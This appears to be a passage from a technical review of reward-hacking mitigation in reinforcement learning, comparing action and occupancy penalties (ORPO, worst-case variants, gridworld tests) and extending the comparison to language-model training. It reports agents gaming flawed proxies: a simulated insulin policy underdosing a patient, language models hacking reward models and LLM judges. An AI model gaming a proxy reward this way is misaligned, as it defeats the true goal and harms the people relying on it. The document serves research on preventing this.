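In another task, the agent decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose action probabilities are close to the base policy's; it is only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. Yet the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range, presumably because the small shortfalls add up.

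An action penalty measures the small difference between the two policies in each dose, while an occupancy penalty compares the glucose levels the policies lead to and therefore reflects the accumulated effect of those differences.

They also prove a general version. For any divergence used in an action penalty, and any scaling of that penalty, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective while losing true reward. In their construction, the base policy has a small chance on each turn of moving permanently from a good state to a bad one, and a second policy has twice that chance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the chances are 1 and 2 percent. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004, but the second policy's discounted time in the good state is a third lower. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the chances of leaving and the action divergence shrink towards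 zero, while the reduction in discounted time stays at about a third.

This is the mechanism behind Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. In the theorem, the penalty is fixed before the task is chosen, so tuning the penalty's weight for each task might still prevent reward hacking. The occupancy bound gives a weight that depends only on the proxy's spread and its correlation with the true reward.

### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

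An action penalty is easy to calculate from the two policies' action probabilities. An occupancy penalty requires the ratio of their visit frequencies, which Laidlaw and colleagues estimate with a discriminator, much as GAIL does. They call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

In each round, ORPO collects runs from the current policy and from the base policy and trains a network $\hat d(s,a)$ to tell them apart. An ideal network outputs $\log(d^{\pi}/d^{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}})$. From the proxy reward for each state-action pair, ORPO then subtracts a penalty of

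$$\lambda\,e^{\hat d(s,a)}\Big/\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}$$

and updates the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Here $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is the average of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's own visits, and the bound suggests a weight of $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A state-action pair that the agent visits ten times as often as the base policy does costs ten times as much as one they visit equally often. As in GAIL, later rewards count too, so the agent also learns to avoid actions that lead to such places. The KL version subtracts $\lambda\hat d$ instead.

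The exponential magnifies the discriminator's mistakes, so Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty and ignore the top and bottom 1 percent of values when estimating $\widehat{\chi^2}$. Without clipping, training failed with numerical errors, but making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller changed little.

### What the comparison found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on actions, on states alone, and on state-action pairs, using both chi-squared and KL divergence. They trained five agents for each penalty and weight, and reported the median true reward at the best weight. The scores below are for chi-squared unless stated otherwise, and higher (less negative) is better.

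The difference was largest in glucose control, where the base policy scored -72.6 (all scores are in thousands) and an agent trained on the proxy without any penalty scored -599.0. The action penalty prevented this drop but, at -74.8, did not improve on the base policy. The state-action occupancy penalty reached -47.6, closing 86 percent of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward (-43.4). With KL as the divergence, the action penalty scored -73.4 and the occupancy penalty -48.9, so whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered far more here than the choice of divergence.

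In pandemic control, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy reward leaves out political costs. The base policy scored -12.26, the action penalty -12.29 and the state occupancy penalty -10.68. The occupancy penalty again scored highest, but its gain was modest given that an agent trained on the true reward scored -2.65.

Traffic control is the exception. In thousands, the base policy scored -2.28, the action penalty -1.29, the state-action occupancy penalty -1.15, and the state-only occupancy penalty -2.18. The claim that occupancy penalties beat action penalties in every task therefore holds only for the better of the two occupancy versions, and choosing the better one gives occupancy penalties two chances to win. One possible reason for the weak state-only result is that the bound covers a state-only penalty only if rewards don't depend on actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating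 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists acceleration, which the agent at least partly controls, among the terms of the traffic reward.

A lucky choice of weight can't explain the glucose result. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 action penalties on this task, 7 with chi-squared and 14 with KL, and none beat the base policy. The state-action chi-squared penalty beat it at three of seven weights. But at the largest weight it scored -113.3, well below the base policy. A strong penalty should keep the agent's behaviour close to the base policy's, so this drop suggests that errors in the discriminator had begun to dominate training.

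### Choosing the weight and training the discriminator

Liu and colleagues object that ORPO's developers chose the penalty weight using the true reward, which is unavailable in practice. The published results partly weaken this objection, because a fixed rule would have found the best weight for the chi-squared occupancy penalty. Relative to the proxy's spread, that weight was the same, $\lambda = 0.2\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, in traffic, pandemic control, glucose control and a small tomato-watering gridworld. But one would still have to choose whether to apply the penalty to states or state-action pairs, and at that weight the state-action version barely beat the base policy in pandemic control. The bound gives this weight only when the correlation between the proxy and true reward is about 0.98, so with weaker proxies the penalty may have been too light for the guarantee to apply.

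Liu and colleagues also criticized how ORPO trains its discriminator. They found that it received only a few updates per round, and that in some tasks the resulting agents still visited state-action pairs the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. An occupancy penalty depends on an accurate estimate of where the two policies go, which an action penalty doesn't need.

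They also replace the lower bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy:

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

For the two numerical cases above, this gives a gain of 0.19 instead of 0.17 and a loss of 0.89 instead of 1.17. Agents trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is unsurprising because the method optimises worst-case return. The new objective still penalises occupancy, so it refines ORPO's approach.

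### Why the penalties coincide for single replies

A chatbot that answers one prompt makes only one move. The prompt is the state and the whole reply is the action, so the probability of a state-action pair is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

The policy does not affect the prompt distribution $P(s)$, so $P(s)$ cancels in the ratio of two policies' occupancies, leaving the ratio of their action probabilities. For any divergence built from that ratio, including KL and chi-squared, the occupancy penalty equals the action penalty averaged over prompts. If each token counts as a separate action, this equality is guaranteed only for KL.

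In chatbot training, therefore, only the choice of divergence, chi-squared or KL, is left to compare. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a small, flawed reward model and measured true reward with a much larger one. True reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The main benefit of chi-squared was reliability across the five training runs. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' replies with the base policy's, the chi-squared models won 52 to 54 percent of the time, while the KL models won between 12 and 54 percent because one of the five hacked its reward.

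KL penalties have had mixed results elsewhere. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B models trained against a language-model judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1, all hacked the judge in much the same way. If the task is a single reply to a prompt, this result counts equally against a KL occupancy penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training pipelines omit the KL penalty.

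Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge for multi-turn agents, but nobody appears to have tested this by training a language agent with an occupancy penalty. The nearest work limits action differences to control occupancy. *TeamTR* (2026), which studies teams of language models, derives a bound on the shift in occupancy from a cap on the average KL per token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds the shift within a single turn, starting both policies from the same history, so its bound doesn't cover drift from one turn to the next.

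The prediction is more plausible for chi-squared than for KL. On whole transcripts, the KL occupancy and action penalties differ only in how they weight the turns, as the tree derivation showed.

### When no weight works

A penalty must be strong enough to discourage reward hacking but weak enough to allow real improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any penalty weight meets both conditions. They compared three policies in each of four gridworlds: a frozen policy, which trained in a safe version of the task and then stopped learning; a hacking policy, which trained on the flawed reward; and an intended policy, which trained on the true reward.

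Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_I$ be the three policies' returns on the flawed reward, and let $D_H$ and $D_I$ be the divergences of the hacking and intended policies' occupancy measures from the frozen policy's. When the hacking policy is farther from the frozen one than the intended policy is, the penalised objective ranks the intended policy first only if

$$\frac{J_H-J_I}{D_H-D_I}<\lambda<\frac{J_I-J_F}{D_I}.$$

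Suppose the frozen, intended and hacking policies earn 5, 8 and 20 on the flawed reward, and the intended and hacking policies diverge from the frozen one by 1 and 3. The penalty weight must be below 3 to favour the intended policy over the frozen one, but above 6 to favour it over the hacking one, so no weight satisfies both conditions. The same is true whenever the hacking policy earns more than the intended one on the flawed reward and is no farther from the frozen policy.

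The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues turned each trained agent into a stochastic policy in two ways. "Soft" policies favour actions with higher estimated value, while "greedy" ones take the action with the highest estimated value, except that 5 percent of the time they choose at random.

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
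|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear valuable, no penalty weight worked. In other environments, the results depended heavily on how the researchers added randomness. Even the successful results are optimistic, because each run could use a different weight.

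However, Opryshko and colleagues didn't train any agent with the penalty. They ranked three fixed policies, and ORPO might have found a fourth that improved on the frozen policy. This fourth policy would still have fallen short of the intended one, but it wouldn't have counted as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The test also didn't include action penalties, so it doesn't show that they would do better.

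Both papers test tomato watering, with apparently opposite results. Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty scored 9.17, compared with 6.24 for the action penalty and 5.86 for the base policy. But their base policy had trained on the true reward, with a 10 percent chance of a random action added afterwards, so it was already close to good behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policy transferred imperfectly from the safe version, which may have left it farther from the intended policy.

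### Implications for imitation

In glucose control, pandemic control and traffic, the base policies were BC-trained models; the glucose policy imitated a standard insulin controller. DMPO's reference model is also a clone. ORPO's agents improved because the proxy reward contained useful information and the penalty kept them from over-optimizing it. Training on the penalty alone would only have reproduced the clone, including any tendency to drift.

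This approach works less well when the reference policy is mediocre, though some alternatives depend on it less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes correcting the proxy reward with human preferences. Its reference policy need not perform well, since it is used only for comparison with the behavior learned from the proxy.

The insulin example supports the idea that small differences in action can take an agent far from familiar states. But in that example, the proxy reward consistently pushed the agent towards lower doses. A cloned agent's mistakes need not all be in the same direction, and no proxy reward drives its drift. An occupancy penalty that limits how far an agent over-optimises a proxy reward may therefore do less for one that hasn't learned how to recover.

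The larger obstacle is the choice of state. Two insulin policies can easily produce the same glucose level by different routes, so the discriminator has plenty of overlap to work with, but whole transcripts from two language agents barely overlap. In the earlier example of a 50-turn task with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 per turn, the divergence over complete runs was about 116. Suppose each run is treated as a single action, and the base policy passes half its tasks on a pass-or-fail proxy with a correlation of 0.6. Even a perfect proxy score is then an improvement of only one standard deviation, while the penalty term is 8.6, which makes the guarantee worthless. An occupancy penalty on the current web page or the contents of a database would be closer to the conditions in which ORPO succeeded.
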